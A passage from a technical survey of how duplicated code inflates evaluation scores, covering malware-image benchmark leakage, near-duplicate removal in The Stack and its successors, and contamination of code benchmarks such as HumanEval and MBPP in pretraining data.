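GIN was level with the best random forest on both datasets when duplicates were included. After they were removed, it came third of eight on MalNet-Tiny and sixth on CICMalDroid, where it nearly tied with two other methods. Liu and colleagues found the reverse, with the graph network ahead. A researcher therefore can't tell which method gained more from copies just by knowing that one is a neural network and the other a random forest. Hossain and colleagues removed the duplicates before splitting the data and retrained the models, so part of each drop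 in performance may come from the smaller training set.

### Programs turned into images

Other detectors are image classifiers trained on pictures of programs. Each byte is a number from 0 to 255 that sets the shade of one gray pixel, and a new row starts after a fixed number of pixels. Programs from the same family often produce similar textures.

In *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks*, Larson and Leach (2026) audited ten malware-image datasets. To find exact copies, they hashed each image's pixels instead of the original file. Two repackaged apps with the same compiled code have different file hashes but produce the same image.

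Larson and Leach used a perceptual hash called pHash to find near-duplicates. The usual version shrinks the image to 32 by 32 pixels and describes it as a sum of light and dark waves. It keeps the 64 broadest waves and records a 1 for each whose strength is above the median and a 0 for the others. Larson and Leach counted two images as near-duplicates if at most four of the 64 bits differed, and they put images linked by a chain of matches into one group.

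pHash records the rough layout of light and dark areas, whereas Jaccard similarity measures how many short passages two files share. If a programmer changes every fifth token in a file, no 5-token shingle survives, but small changes scattered across a program may barely alter its image at that scale. If someone moves the first half of a file to the end, nearly all the shingles survive, but the image looks quite different. A difference of four bits also doesn't correspond to any fixed share of changed code.

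Larson and Leach therefore checked the matches against the programs themselves. In MOTIF, a dataset of Windows malware, they compared files using TLSH, a hash designed to give similar files a low distance. The median distance was 4 for pairs whose images differed by one to four bits, and 280 for other pairs from the same family. The threshold evidently picks out close variants rather than any two members of a family.

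### Copies in the published splits

The table shows the share of test images with a copy in the training set. MaleVis contains Windows programs, and the other three datasets contain Android apps.

| Dataset | Split | Exact copy | Exact or near copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaleVis | Published | 5.1% | 50.6% |
| MalNet-Tiny | Published | 14.9% | 36.2% |
| MalNet-Image | Published | 14.4% | 40.7% |
| AndroDex, original apps | Random | 32.3% | 44.3% |

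*MalNet* (Freitas, Duggal and Chau, 2021) introduced MalNet-Image, a collection of over 1.2 million images from which repeated APK hashes had been removed. Larson and Leach confirmed that none were left. All the exact copies in the rows for MalNet-Image and its subset MalNet-Tiny come from different APKs that produce the same image.

In AndroDex, file hashing works as well as pixel hashing, but both find only identical copies. They remove 32.3 of the 44.3 percentage points of leakage, and the remaining 12 points are near copies. In MaleVis, exact matching would miss nine-tenths of the leakage. Even if all 64 bits must agree, 38.3% of MaleVis test images still have a match in training, so this result doesn't depend on a generous threshold.

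Researchers still use these splits. *Image-Based Malware Type Classification on MalNet-Image Tiny* (2026) tests its models on the 17,486 images in MalNet-Tiny's published test set. Based on the audit's figure, about 6,300 of them have a copy in the training set.

### Accuracy without the copies

Larson and Leach trained image classifiers on random splits, then removed the copies and retrained the classifiers. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-50, one of these classifiers. The last column compares a single trained model's accuracy on leaked test images with its accuracy on the other test images, after adjusting for the mix of classes.

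| Dataset | With copies | Without copies | Lead on leaked images, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalNet-Tiny | 78.7% | 70.3% | 21 |
| MaleVis | 96.4% | 90.3% | 20 |
| AndroDex | 96.3% | 92.7% | 5 |
| MOTIF | 63.4% | 52.9% | 33 |
| Malimg | 99.6% | 99.1% | 6 (not significant) |

Removing copies did not measurably lower scores on Malimg, another Windows dataset, although about 33% of its test images have a copy in the training set. The task is so easy that a simple model classifies 98.4% of the images correctly from 32-by-32-pixel thumbnails.

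For MalNet-Tiny, the weighted average from the first section and retraining give similar estimates of the inflation. On the published split, the model scored 22 points higher on leaked images than on the others. Since 36.2% of images are leaked, the inflation is about 8 points, close to the 8.4-point fall on the random splits when the model was retrained.

Larson and Leach also ruled out the smaller training set as the cause, which the SecretBench study had not done. They kept the clean test set and trained on every other image that had no copy in it, including images that repeated one another. This gave up to 2.3 times as many training images, but accuracy stayed within 1.3 points of the result without repeats. Training on copies of the test images had raised accuracy, but extra copies of other programs hardly helped.

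The three image classifiers in the audit ranked in the same order after copies were removed on every dataset except Malimg, where two of them were nearly tied. Simpler methods lost more accuracy, so the copies had made them look closer to neural networks than they are on new programs. One such method finds the training image with the closest pHash and repeats its label, much like the naive lookup that Allamanis suggests as a test for copies. On the five datasets where ResNet-50 lost accuracy, it lost 4 to 11 points, while the lookup method lost 17 to 34.

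Converting programs to images can create near-duplicates. MOTIF's creators had already removed duplicates from the malware dataset, and only 2.2% of its programs have a near-duplicate when compared by features such as size and imported functions. When Larson and Leach converted the same programs to images, 19.7% had one. Removing near-duplicates did not reduce the accuracy of a detector trained on the features, but it lowered the accuracy of ResNet-50, trained on the images, by 10.5 points.

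### Known families in a realistic test

Deployed scanners encounter known malware. Industry partners told Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (*Beyond the TESSERACT*, 2025) that old malware still circulates years after it first appeared. A test with only new families would therefore understate how much malware a scanner catches.

Removing copies doesn't produce such a test, however. Larson and Leach divided each family's distinct images between training and testing, so most test images still belong to a family the model has trained on. The accuracy of 70.3% on MalNet-Tiny likewise measures how well the model classifies new programs of known types. A scanner doesn't need a trained model to recognize exact copies, because it can hash the compiled code. Liu and colleagues propose a "leak-aware" detector that takes the distinction between memorization and generalization into account.

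If copies stay in the test set, the split determines how realistic their share is. Larson and Leach also split MOTIF by date, training on malware from before February 2020 and testing on malware from the following 16 months. Only 2.3% of the test images had a near-duplicate in the training set, compared with about 18% in random splits of the same size. Accuracy was 21%, compared with 45% in the random splits, though newer malware may also be harder to classify. The share of copies among the malware scanned in practice is probably higher than 2.3%, since MOTIF lists each program once, however widely it spread.

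The share of known families also depends on how researchers collect the apps. Chow and colleagues compared two datasets covering 2014 to 2018. In the first, new families steadily replaced those from 2014, while the second showed no clear trend. All five detectors they tested scored higher on the second dataset.

Tegegn and Rubin tested six detectors under conditions closer to real use, training on two years of apps and testing on the next two. On apps from Google's store, F1 ranged from 65.1 to 93.5 depending on the detector and the years, whereas papers that introduce such detectors typically report about 95. They also changed the labels and the selection of apps, so copies explain only part of the difference. A deliberately naive classifier that used only the names of the code packages in each app did about as well as the six detectors. These names often identify bundled libraries that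 many otherwise different apps share.

*Static Attribution of Android Residential Proxy Malware Using Graph Kernels* (2026) puts all apps that share any DEX file into one group and never splits a group, to keep shared code from appearing in both the training and test sets. Chains of shared files can make these groups very large. In one case, 1,092 apps containing software from the same provider formed only 28 groups, which leaves few independent examples for testing.

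## The Stack and its successors: near-duplicate removal before training

In the experiments so far, the training and test sets came from the same collection, so copies of one program could end up in both. Developers of language models that write code usually train a model to predict the next token in a huge corpus of code (pretraining), then test it on programming problems written separately. Removing duplicates from the corpus changes what the model learns without changing the test problems, and in most of the experiments below it raised the score.

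### HumanEval, MBPP and pass@k

HumanEval has 164 Python problems. Each one gives the model the first line of a function and a description of what it should do. The model writes the rest, and a program runs hidden tests on the result. MBPP has shorter descriptions, written by crowd workers. Each problem comes with three tests, and 500 of the problems are reserved for evaluating models.

A model can write a different program at each attempt, so researchers usually let it try several times. The score pass@k is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in k attempts. Kocetkov, Li and colleagues (2022), in *The Stack*, generated 200 programs per problem and estimated pass@k from those. If c of n programs pass the tests, a random selection of k programs contains at least one correct program with probability

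1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The average over all problems is pass@k. If two of the 200 programs are correct, the problem contributes 1% to pass@1, 9.8% to pass@10 and 75% to pass@100. A high pass@100 therefore shows that a model can occasionally find a solution, while pass@1 is closer to what a user gets who accepts the first answer.

### From 52 billion files to 5 billion

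The Stack is a dataset for training code models, built by BigCode, an open research collaboration. Kocetkov and colleagues downloaded 137 million GitHub repositories containing 51.76 billion files. Only 5.28 billion of these were distinct, so about 90% were redundant exact copies. Git, the version-control program that GitHub is built on, identifies each file by a hash of its contents, and the researchers used these hashes to store each distinct file only once.

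The share is higher than the 80% that Lopes and colleagues found in 2017, but their study included only four languages and left out forks, whereas Kocetkov and colleagues don't mention excluding forks.

They then selected 317 million files in 30 languages whose licences place few restrictions on reuse, and looked for near-duplicates among them. Their program splits each file at every character that is neither a letter nor a digit, drops files with fewer than ten tokens, and compares the rest using MinHash signatures of 256 numbers. Files count as near-duplicates if their Jaccard similarity exceeds 0.85. Near-duplicate removal discarded a further 38.6% of the files, which contained 53.7% of the text.

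The removed files averaged about 14 kilobytes, compared with 7 for the remaining files. One likely reason is that a fixed threshold allows more edits in a long file than in a short one.

The keep rule limits the damage from chains of matches. The program keeps enough files from each group that every file it removes matches one it kept. If A matches B and B matches C, but A doesn't match C, the program can keep B alone but not A alone, because C would then be removed with no similar file left in the dataset.

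### Models trained with and without near-duplicates

Kocetkov and colleagues trained 350-million-parameter models on several versions of the Python data to see how near-duplicates affect a model. All versions were already free of exact copies. One set contained only permissively licensed files, and the other contained files from all repositories.

| Python training data | HumanEval, pass@1 | HumanEval, pass@100 | MBPP, pass@1 | MBPP, pass@100 |
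|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive licences, with near-duplicates | 11.0% | 27.2% | 11.6% | 45.0% |
| Permissive licences, near-duplicates removed | 13.9% | 37.0% | 15.9% | 54.7% |
| The same, benchmark problems also removed | 12.9% | 36.0% | – | – |
| All licences, with near-duplicates | 13.1% | 36.7% | 17.4% | 53.6% |
| All licences, near-duplicates removed | 16.6% | 44.0% | 23.0% | 61.0% |
| The same, benchmark problems also removed | 17.3% | 45.5% | 21.8% | 58.3% |

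Removing near-duplicates raised pass@1 by 3 to 6 points and pass@100 by 7 to 10. It also made up for a much smaller dataset. The permissive Python files without near-duplicates took up 80 gigabytes, and the model trained on them did about as well as the one trained on 738 gigabytes of Python under all licences with near-duplicates included. (Both sizes are from before some final filtering.)

Every model processed 236 billion tokens in training, regardless of dataset size. In the permissive Python data, 58% of the text was in files that near-duplicate removal would delete, so a model trained on the full dataset spent more than half of its training on variants of files that also appeared elsewhere in the data. The model trained without those files went through the remaining ones about 2.4 times as often. Both models trained on repeated text, but near-duplicate removal spread the repetition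 about evenly across files instead of concentrating it in those with many copies.

Some of the gain may come from removing less useful files rather than from removing duplication itself. The deleted Python files were on average more than twice as long as the ones that stayed, and long files with many near-copies may include a lot of generated code or data tables that are of little use for training. Deleting equally long files that have no near-copies would separate the two explanations, but the paper reports no such test.

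### Benchmark problems in the training data

After training the models, Kocetkov and colleagues discovered that some training files contained benchmark problems. They searched for the exact text of the problem descriptions and found HumanEval problems in 336 permissively licensed Python files. Near-duplicate removal had deleted 36% of the files in this set, but it left 292 of those 336. Comparing whole files is a poor way to find such quotations because a file can quote a problem in the middle of otherwise different code.

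They deleted the affected files and retrained two of the models. On HumanEval, pass@100 fell by one point for the model trained on permissively licensed data and rose by 1.5 points for the model trained on data under all licences. They suggest that small models memorize little and that few files were affected. Their search would also have missed reworded problems, so some may have stayed in the data.

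The reruns also give a rough idea of how much scores vary between training runs. Deleting the benchmark's own problems shouldn't make a model better at it, so the rise of 1.5 points is probably chance. On MBPP, pass@100 fell by 2.7 points, although only one of the deleted files contained any MBPP problems. That file may have contained many of them, but the drop could also be chance. A difference of one to three points between two models is therefore weak evidence that one is better. The change of 7 to 10 points from removing near-duplicates is harder to attribute to chance.

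### Why these scores rose when others fell

Removing copies lowered the score in most of the earlier experiments but raised it in The Stack. These results are compatible because the two kinds of experiment measure different things.

Removing copied items from a test set lowers a model's score because the old score included answers the model could remember. The model itself hasn't changed, so it is no worse at new code. Removing near-duplicates from a pretraining corpus and training again produces a different model, which is scored on the same test. If its score is higher, it solves more of the problems than the old model did.

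In Allamanis's results, code2vec's F1 fell from 51.0 to 44.7 when duplicates were removed from the test set, then rose to 46.0 after the model was retrained without duplicates. The drop came from measuring the same model more accurately, while retraining improved the model slightly. A reader who compared only 51.0 and 46.0 might wrongly conclude that deduplication had made the model worse.

BigCode's dataset page, *the stack*, warns that The Stack's many near-duplicates can leak into a test split, so a researcher who holds back part of the dataset for testing may again have copied code in both the training and test sets. Perplexity on such a split can be misleadingly low even if the same model's HumanEval score is sound.

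### Measuring the threshold trade-off

The 2022 pipeline compared files as sets of single tokens. While developing SantaCoder, Ben Allal and colleagues tested this method on 200,000 Python files by checking its groups against the files' true similarities. At a threshold of 0.85, about 20% were false positives. The researchers settled on 5-token shingles and a threshold of 0.7 after finding good duplicates at similarities as low as 0.65.

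A lower threshold doesn't necessarily match more files when the shingles are longer. For example, the old settings would match the earlier copy of `total` with one renamed variable, but the new ones wouldn't.

The reverse happens when a programmer adds a block of new code. Suppose a file has 300 tokens, 100 of them distinct, and someone inserts a 60-token passage that introduces 20 new names. The single-token similarity is 100/120, or 0.83, just too low for the old settings. If no shingle repeats, the two versions share 292 of 360 shingles, a similarity of 0.81, well above the new threshold.

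Ben Allal and colleagues ran the new settings on data that had already been through the old ones, and this removed another 16% to 20% of the files. Among files with a true similarity above 0.85, the new settings still missed 24% of duplicates, down from 35% with the old ones.

They then trained 1.1-billion-parameter models on Java, JavaScript and Python, with and without this second round of deduplication. They tested the models on versions of HumanEval and MBPP translated into each language, and on a third test in which the model has to reproduce one missing line exactly.

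| Language | HumanEval, pass@100 | MBPP, pass@100 | Missing line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 35% → 38% | 54% → 55% | 64% → 66% |
| JavaScript | 33% → 37% | 64% → 66% | 61% → 57% |
| Python | 36% → 37% | 67% → 71% | 42% → 45% |

According to the report's text, HumanEval rose by one to three points and MBPP by one to four, although the rounded HumanEval scores for JavaScript differ by four. These gains are much smaller than those in The Stack, as expected from a second round. Three of the six gains are smaller than the 2.7-point difference in The Stack's reruns, which may be due to chance, and the other three are only three or four points. All six pass@100 scores rose, but they come from the same two models, so one lucky training run could have raised them all.

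Ben Allal and colleagues don't explain the fall in the score for filling in missing JavaScript lines. It may be due to chance, because the final SantaCoder model, trained for twice as long with the stricter deduplication and a filter on comments, scored 60%. The second round made almost no difference to the score for writing descriptions of Python functions (17.65 BLEU compared with 17.67).

Deleting data does not always raise scores. In the same experiments, keeping only files from repositories with at least five GitHub stars removed 65% to 75% of the text and lowered all six pass@100 scores by three to five points. HumanEval scores were already diverging early in training, which suggests that the smaller dataset wasn't the only cause.

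BigCode later applied a stronger near-duplicate filter to the dataset itself. According to BigCode's *the stack dedup*, the deduplicated version shrank from 3 to 2.7 terabytes, partly because some developers had asked for their code to be removed.

### Whole repositories or single files

Deleting duplicate files one at a time leaves gaps in projects. If 50 projects contain the same file of helper functions and only one copy is kept, the other 49 projects call functions that are no longer in their files. In *DeepSeek-Coder*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2024) wanted their models to learn how the files in a project depend on each other. They sorted each project's files so that each file came after the ones it uses, joined them into one long text, and compared these texts to find near-duplicates, so that each project was either kept or removed as a whole.

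The disadvantage of comparing whole projects is that they can share many files without being near-duplicates. Two projects of 20 equally long files that share ten files have a similarity of about 10/30, or 0.33. At a threshold of 0.7, a program that compares whole projects would keep both, including both copies of the ten files. Two projects of equal size would have to share about 82% of their shingles to match at that threshold.

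Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *OpenCoder*, compared the two approaches on 486 million Python files from 11 million repositories. They also tried a third, which joins files at random, cuts the result into chunks of 4,096 tokens and removes near-duplicate chunks.

| Deduplication by | Tokens left (billions) |
|---|---|
| File | 32.7 |
| File, then chunk | 32.7 |
| Repository | 99.5 |
| Repository, then chunk | 72.4 |
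| Chunk | 324.7 |

Removing duplicates by comparing whole repositories left three times as much text as comparing files. Of the 99.5 billion tokens left after comparing repositories, about 52 billion were in files identical to another file in the set. Comparing chunks worked worst, probably because files are joined at random before they are cut into chunks, so copies of the same file end up next to different files and are cut at different points.

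Huang and colleagues then trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on the resulting datasets. The model trained on data deduplicated by file did clearly better on HumanEval and MBPP than the one trained on data deduplicated by repository. Removing duplicate chunks after removing duplicate repositories improved the scores, but they remained below those from deduplication by file.

This is good evidence against repository-level deduplication for models that write single functions, but it doesn't address Guo and colleagues' argument. HumanEval and MBPP problems each fit in one function, so they don't test whether a model has learned how files in a project work together. A fair test would need problems that depend on several files. It would also need a third dataset, deduplicated by file but with the remaining files still grouped by project, to separate the effect of missing files from the effect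 of grouping.

The experiment also provides little evidence about near-duplicates, at least if it used the settings of OpenCoder's main pipeline. That pipeline divides signatures of 2,048 numbers into 16 bands of 128, so two files need a similarity of about 0.98 to have an even chance of sharing a band. A 300-token file and a copy with one changed token have a similarity of 0.97, and the pipeline would find that pair only 19% of the time. Across all languages, exact hashing marked nearly 75% of files as copies, while MinHash removed only 6% of the file volume. The advantage of comparing files may therefore come mostly from removing exact copies.

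### Deduplication practice in 2026

Hugging Face's *The Stack v3*, released in 2026, keeps SantaCoder's settings of 5-token shingles and a threshold of 0.7. The full collection covers 224 million repositories as of August 2025. It includes all near-duplicates and labels each file with its group number, so researchers can choose which files to keep or assign whole groups to training or testing. The training version keeps one file per group, preferring the repository with the most stars, then the most forks. Unlike SantaCoder's unsuccessful star filter, this rule keeps every file without near-duplicates, even if its repository has few stars.

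Deduplication for the second version of The Stack compared files only with others in the same language, while deduplication for the third compared them across languages. It also checked the estimated similarity of each candidate pair. Hugging Face says this check eliminates false positives, but a few could remain because an estimate from 256 hashes has a standard error of about 0.03 at the threshold. Near-duplicate removal cut the first two versions by more than half but the third by only 13%, from 113.7 to 99.3 terabytes. The dataset card doesn't explain the difference, but two possible reasons are the stricter checking and the decision not to download forks with fewer than five stars.

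Tu and colleagues kept even more copies when they built UltraData-Code, retaining about half of each group of near-duplicates. This reduces a pair to one file but leaves about 500 files from a group of 1,000. They describe no separate step for removing exact copies, so many of those 500 files may be identical.

Deduplication and the removal of some data files reduced the cleaned dataset from 7.11 billion files to 3.98 billion. Deduplication alone removed 45.5% of the Python files. Because this deduplication rule deletes at most half of any group of near-duplicates, at least 91% of the Python files must have belonged to such a group.

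Their matching is also stricter for some languages than for others. The program divides signatures into 17 bands of 15 numbers and requires candidate pairs to share one, two or three bands, depending on the language, rather than checking their similarity. The table gives the chance that it links two files directly.

| Similarity | One band (Go, Rust, R) | Three bands (Python, JavaScript, PHP) |
|---|---|---|
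| 0.85 | 79% | 18% |
| 0.9 | 98% | 71% |
| 0.95 | more than 99.9% | 99.7% |

Two Go files with a similarity of 0.85 will therefore usually end up in the same group, while two equally similar Python files usually won't unless other files connect them. The program also compares only files with the same extension, so if someone copies a C header from a `.h` file into a `.hpp` file, both copies stay.

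Tu and colleagues trained the same one-billion-parameter model further on 10 billion tokens from different datasets. It averaged 25.2% on four Python benchmarks with their deduplicated Python files, which keep half of each group, and 29.0% with the Python part of The Stack v3, which keeps one file per group. They didn't test the two rules directly, and the datasets also went through different filters, so these results don't show which rule is better.

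Choosing which files to train on had a much larger effect. When Tu and colleagues trained only on the files in their deduplicated Python data that contain algorithms, the average rose from 25.2% to 43.1%. Replacing half of those files with programming exercises that another model had written based on such code raised the average to 46.4%.

### What HumanEval scores mean now

In 2022, the best 350-million-parameter model in The Stack's experiments solved 17% of HumanEval at the first attempt. By late 2024, Huang and colleagues listed OpenCoder's eight-billion-parameter chat model at 83.5% and the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder at 88.4%. Qwen2.5-Coder's score leaves only 19 of the 164 problems unsolved, so HumanEval can no longer be used to distinguish strong models.

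HumanEval is still useful for comparing datasets, because a small model trained briefly on each one scores well below the maximum. Tu and colleagues used it this way in 2026, and their models, which were trained further on Python data, scored between 18% and 49%. But experiments on small models can't show how much a large model would gain from near-duplicate removal. Kocetkov and colleagues tested only models with 350 million parameters. Larger models tend to memorize more of what they see repeatedly, so they could gain more, though they could also gain less if they have enough capacity to learn both the copies and everything else.

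## Pretraining data that overlaps later test sets

Pretraining data may include a dataset's test items even after researchers remove every duplicate from that dataset. Developers usually pretrain a code model on a large general collection, and researchers then train it further on a smaller dataset for one task (fine-tuning). If both collections come from GitHub, the same function may appear once in each. Deduplicating the smaller dataset can't reveal this overlap, because the other copy is in the pretraining collection, which the researchers may never have examined.

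*On Inter-dataset Code Duplication and Data Leakage in Large Language Models* measures this overlap for CodeSearchNet, a collection of 6.4 million pieces of code. CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and UniXcoder, which several earlier experiments used, all pretrained on it. The researchers ran Allamanis's program, with its original thresholds, on CodeSearchNet's Java and Python code and five fine-tuning datasets. (Python-150 is not the Python-150k that Allamanis studied.)

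| Fine-tuning dataset | Task | Items with a copy in CodeSearchNet |
|---|---|---|
| CodeTrans | Translating Java to C# | 22.8% |
| Python-150 | Describing or finding Python functions | 15.0% |
| TL-CodeSum | Describing Java functions | 13.8% |
| FunCom | Describing Java functions | Under 5% |
| BigCloneBench | Recognizing Java clones | Under 5% |

### Models pretrained with and without the overlap

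To measure the effect on scores, the researchers pretrained two versions of each model, each on about 129,000 functions. The versions shared 100,000 of these. The exposed version's other 29,000 overlap with the fine-tuning datasets, while the unexposed version's do not. The researchers then fine-tuned both versions in the same way and tested them on the same items, all of which were in the exposed version's pretraining data.

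The result depends on the fine-tuning method. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's parameters. LoRA leaves them fixed and trains small added matrices, and prefix tuning trains only a few extra vectors that steer the fixed model. The table shows the exposed version's gain in points, measured by BLEU for translation and description and by mean reciprocal rank (out of 100) for search.

| Task | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Prefix tuning |
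|---|---|---|---|
| CodeTrans, translation | 0.14 | 0.96 | 11.25 |
| Python-150, description | 0.17 | 0.86 | 1.19 |
| TL-CodeSum, description | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Python-150, search | 0.73 | 1.22 | 1.21 |

All the gains with the lighter methods were statistically significant, but with full fine-tuning only those on TL-CodeSum and code search were. The researchers suggest that full fine-tuning overwrites more of what a model learned in pretraining, although it produced the largest gain on TL-CodeSum.

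These gains apply only to the overlapping items. Those items make up 13.6% of the TL-CodeSum test set, so a 1.25-point gain on them raises the overall score by about 0.17 points. Even the 11.25-point gain on CodeTrans would add only about 2.5 points to the overall score.

The exposed model can't have remembered the CodeTrans translations, because its pretraining data contained Java and Python but no C#. It had seen only the Java inputs. It may have handled familiar Java code better, or the 29,000 overlapping functions may have been more useful for pretraining than the ones that replaced them. Scores on the test items without copies would help distinguish these explanations.

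For code search, the researchers compared seen and unseen items. They froze between one and 11 of each model's 12 layers during fine-tuning to preserve more of its pretraining. Each additional frozen layer lowered the exposed model's score by 0.25 points on seen items and 0.41 on unseen ones. The unexposed model's score fell by nearly the same amount on both, 0.37 and 0.38 points respectively. In the public versions of CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and UniXcoder, the gap between seen and unseen items also widened as more layers were frozen, which suggests that these models also retain some of the overlapping code.

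### Questions, answers and pairs

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Means Overestimation?*, tested which parts of a test item raise scores when they leak into pretraining data. They pretrained two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on CodeSearchNet with test material added in one of four forms: inputs alone, outputs alone, both as separate items, or each input joined to its output. They then fine-tuned the models on up to 100,000 examples for 50 passes. None of the four additions raised the scores significantly.

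Without fine-tuning, GPT-2 did benefit from the pairs. Its scores for generated code rose by 14% to 85% in relative terms on CrystalBLEU, a version of BLEU that ignores sequences common to most code. The scores were probably very low to begin with, since GPT-2 scored less than 2 out of 100 even after fine-tuning.

Extensive fine-tuning may therefore remove most of the advantage, but people often use large language models without fine-tuning them for the task. Yang, Lin and colleagues could not retrain LLaMA (33 billion parameters) or StarCoder (15.5 billion), so they changed the test. For each task, they took 100 functions with descriptions from a model's training data and made a second version of each by consistently renaming functions and variables. The models scored 5.6% to 21.8% higher on the originals when generating code and 6.5% to 18.4% higher when describing it. For Java generation,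 StarCoder's CrystalBLEU score was 27.9 on the originals and 25.4 on the renamed versions.

The difference in results between original and renamed full pairs probably comes from the models having seen each description next to its code, rather than from renamed code being harder to handle in general. When only the inputs or only the outputs came from the training data, the models did about as well on the renamed versions as on the originals, and sometimes better.

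### Leaked items in 83 benchmarks

In *LessLeak-Bench*, Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues (2025) searched StarCoder's training data for items from 83 software engineering benchmarks. Checking about 109,000 benchmark items against 46 million files in the matching languages would have required 1.7 trillion comparisons, so they used MinHash to select candidate pairs. They split the text into runs of two tokens and set a Jaccard threshold of 0.7.

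These loose settings flagged about 6,700 pairs. Two people independently judged each pair, and a third settled disagreements. They confirmed only 1,950 pairs as exact copies or equivalent code, so an automatic count would have greatly overstated the leakage. They rejected all 1,330 pairs flagged for one Java code-review benchmark.

| Language | Benchmarks | Average leakage rate | Leaked share of all items | Worst benchmark |
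|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 36 | 4.8% | 1.3% | QuixBugs, 100% |
| Java | 27 | 2.8% | 1.9% | BigCloneBench, 55.7% |
| C/C++ | 20 | 0.7% | 0.5% | One part of CodeEditorBench, 8.3% |

The averages give every benchmark equal weight, so QuixBugs, with only 40 items, accounts for 2.8 of Python's 4.8 percentage points. Pooling the items makes Java's rate higher than Python's. Zhou and colleagues give a rate of 10.8% for APPS, a collection of programming problems, but this appears to be an error, since 108 leaked items out of 10,000 is 1.08%. Correcting it would lower the Python average to about 4.5%.

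StarCoder's training data included a copy of the QuixBugs repository, so the whole benchmark leaked. Nearly all the leaked BigCloneBench items came from one copy of the search engine Elasticsearch. Some other benchmarks took problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site whose users often publish their solutions on GitHub. Others shared source projects with the training data. About 9% of SWE-bench, which tests models on real bug fixes, also leaked.

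BigCloneBench's 55.7% overlap with pretraining data may matter less than it seems, because the task is to decide whether two functions are clones, and a copy of Elasticsearch contains the functions but not the answers. QuixBugs, by contrast, includes a corrected version of each faulty program, so a copy of it would contain the answers.

Zhou and colleagues used MinHash to search StarCoder's data and found only 1.8% of HumanEval and 0.4% of MBPP. These rates are probably too low, because MinHash compares a benchmark item with a whole file, and even an exact copy inside a long file has a low Jaccard similarity.

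Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, avoided this problem by sliding a window as long as the benchmark's solution across each file. They then used a plagiarism detector that ignores names to compare the structure of the 500 closest passages with the solution's. They found perfect matches in the same model's Python training data for 18.9% of HumanEval's solutions and 20.8% of MBPP's test-set solutions.

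Some of these matches are accidental. For example, the solution to an MBPP problem about finding the next smaller number returns `N - 1`, which also appears in unrelated functions that subtract one. The true rate of copying therefore probably lies between the two studies' figures.

### Removing benchmark text from training data

The developers of StarCoder had tried to keep HumanEval and MBPP out of its training data. *StarCoder* (2023) describes deleting every file that contained a description or solution from either benchmark, a description from APPS, or text from two other benchmarks. Python had the most matches, with 558 files. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) uses the same list but ignores whitespace, so differences in indentation or line breaks no longer hide a match. In outline, the test looks like this:

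```python
def squeeze(text):
    return "".join(text.split())

remove_file = any(squeeze(item) in squeeze(file)
                  for item in benchmark_texts)
```

Decontamination removes every training file that matches a benchmark, whereas deduplication compares training files with one another and keeps one copy of each. For example, if a HumanEval solution occurs in three files, deduplication keeps all three when the files are otherwise different and one when they are identical. The model trains on the solution either way. Decontamination deletes all three files, but it doesn't remove duplicates of files that contain no benchmark text.

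Substring matching protects only the benchmarks on the filter's list, and StarCoder's list did not include QuixBugs. StarCoder 2's developers did not apply the filter to some sources, including software documentation and Wikipedia.

Exact matching finds a test solution only when the whole solution matches, so renaming one variable is enough to hide it. *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (2024) describes a looser rule that deletes any training text sharing a run of ten words with a test item. This rule catches partial copies but misses a rewrite that changes at least one word in every ten.

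### Rewritten copies

Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, tested how much training on rewritten test problems helps a model. They had a language model rewrite the HumanEval problems with different names, style and implementation, and try again whenever a check for shared word sequences still flagged a rewrite. They then fine-tuned CodeLlama on the rewrites. The table shows pass@1 on the original problems.

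| Training material | CodeLlama 7B | CodeLlama 13B |
|---|---|---|
| No HumanEval material | 32.9% | 36.0% |
| Rewritten in Python | 67.7% | 81.1% |
| Translated into C | 45.7% | 48.2% |
| Translated into five languages | 59.8% | 67.1% |
| Original test items | 100% | 100% |

With the Python rewrites, the larger model scored higher than GPT-4 did at the time (67.0%). The researchers kept only rewrites that passed the check, so the experiment can't measure how often such a check misses rewritten copies in ordinary data.

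An alternative is to compare embeddings, lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A strict similarity threshold misses rewritten problems, while a loose one flags different problems on the same topic. Yang, Chiang and colleagues therefore used embeddings only to select candidate matches, which GPT-4 then judged. They found rewritten or copied versions of 12.8% of HumanEval's problems in CodeAlpaca, a set of exercises written by GPT-3.5. Training exercises written by a model can therefore include benchmark problems even if no person copied them.

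Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how well existing filters catch naturally occurring rewrites. They searched 1% of the pretraining data and all the later training data of Olmo 3, an open language model, again using embeddings and then a language model as judge. They found a match for every MBPP problem and for 76% of the problems from the contest site CodeForces. The table shows what share of these matching pairs each filter would have removed.

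| Filter | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| 50 characters in common (used for GPT-4) | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| 13 consecutive words in common (used for GPT-3) | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Olmo 3's own filter | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| MinHash at 0.8, with a check for 13-word runs | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| All tested filters combined | 10.9% | 0.6% |

However, their definition of a match is broad enough to include training items that pose a more general problem or supply the idea needed for the test problem. The functions MBPP requires, such as one that flattens a nested list, are so basic that any large collection of Python is likely to contain many equivalents. Many of these may have been written independently, like the Type 4 clones in the first section.

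Spiesberger and colleagues also fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies of half the MBPP problems and tested it on both halves. Before fine-tuning, it solved 46.4% of MBPP.

| Fine-tuning material | Problems with a copy | Other MBPP problems | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| Rewritten copies | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

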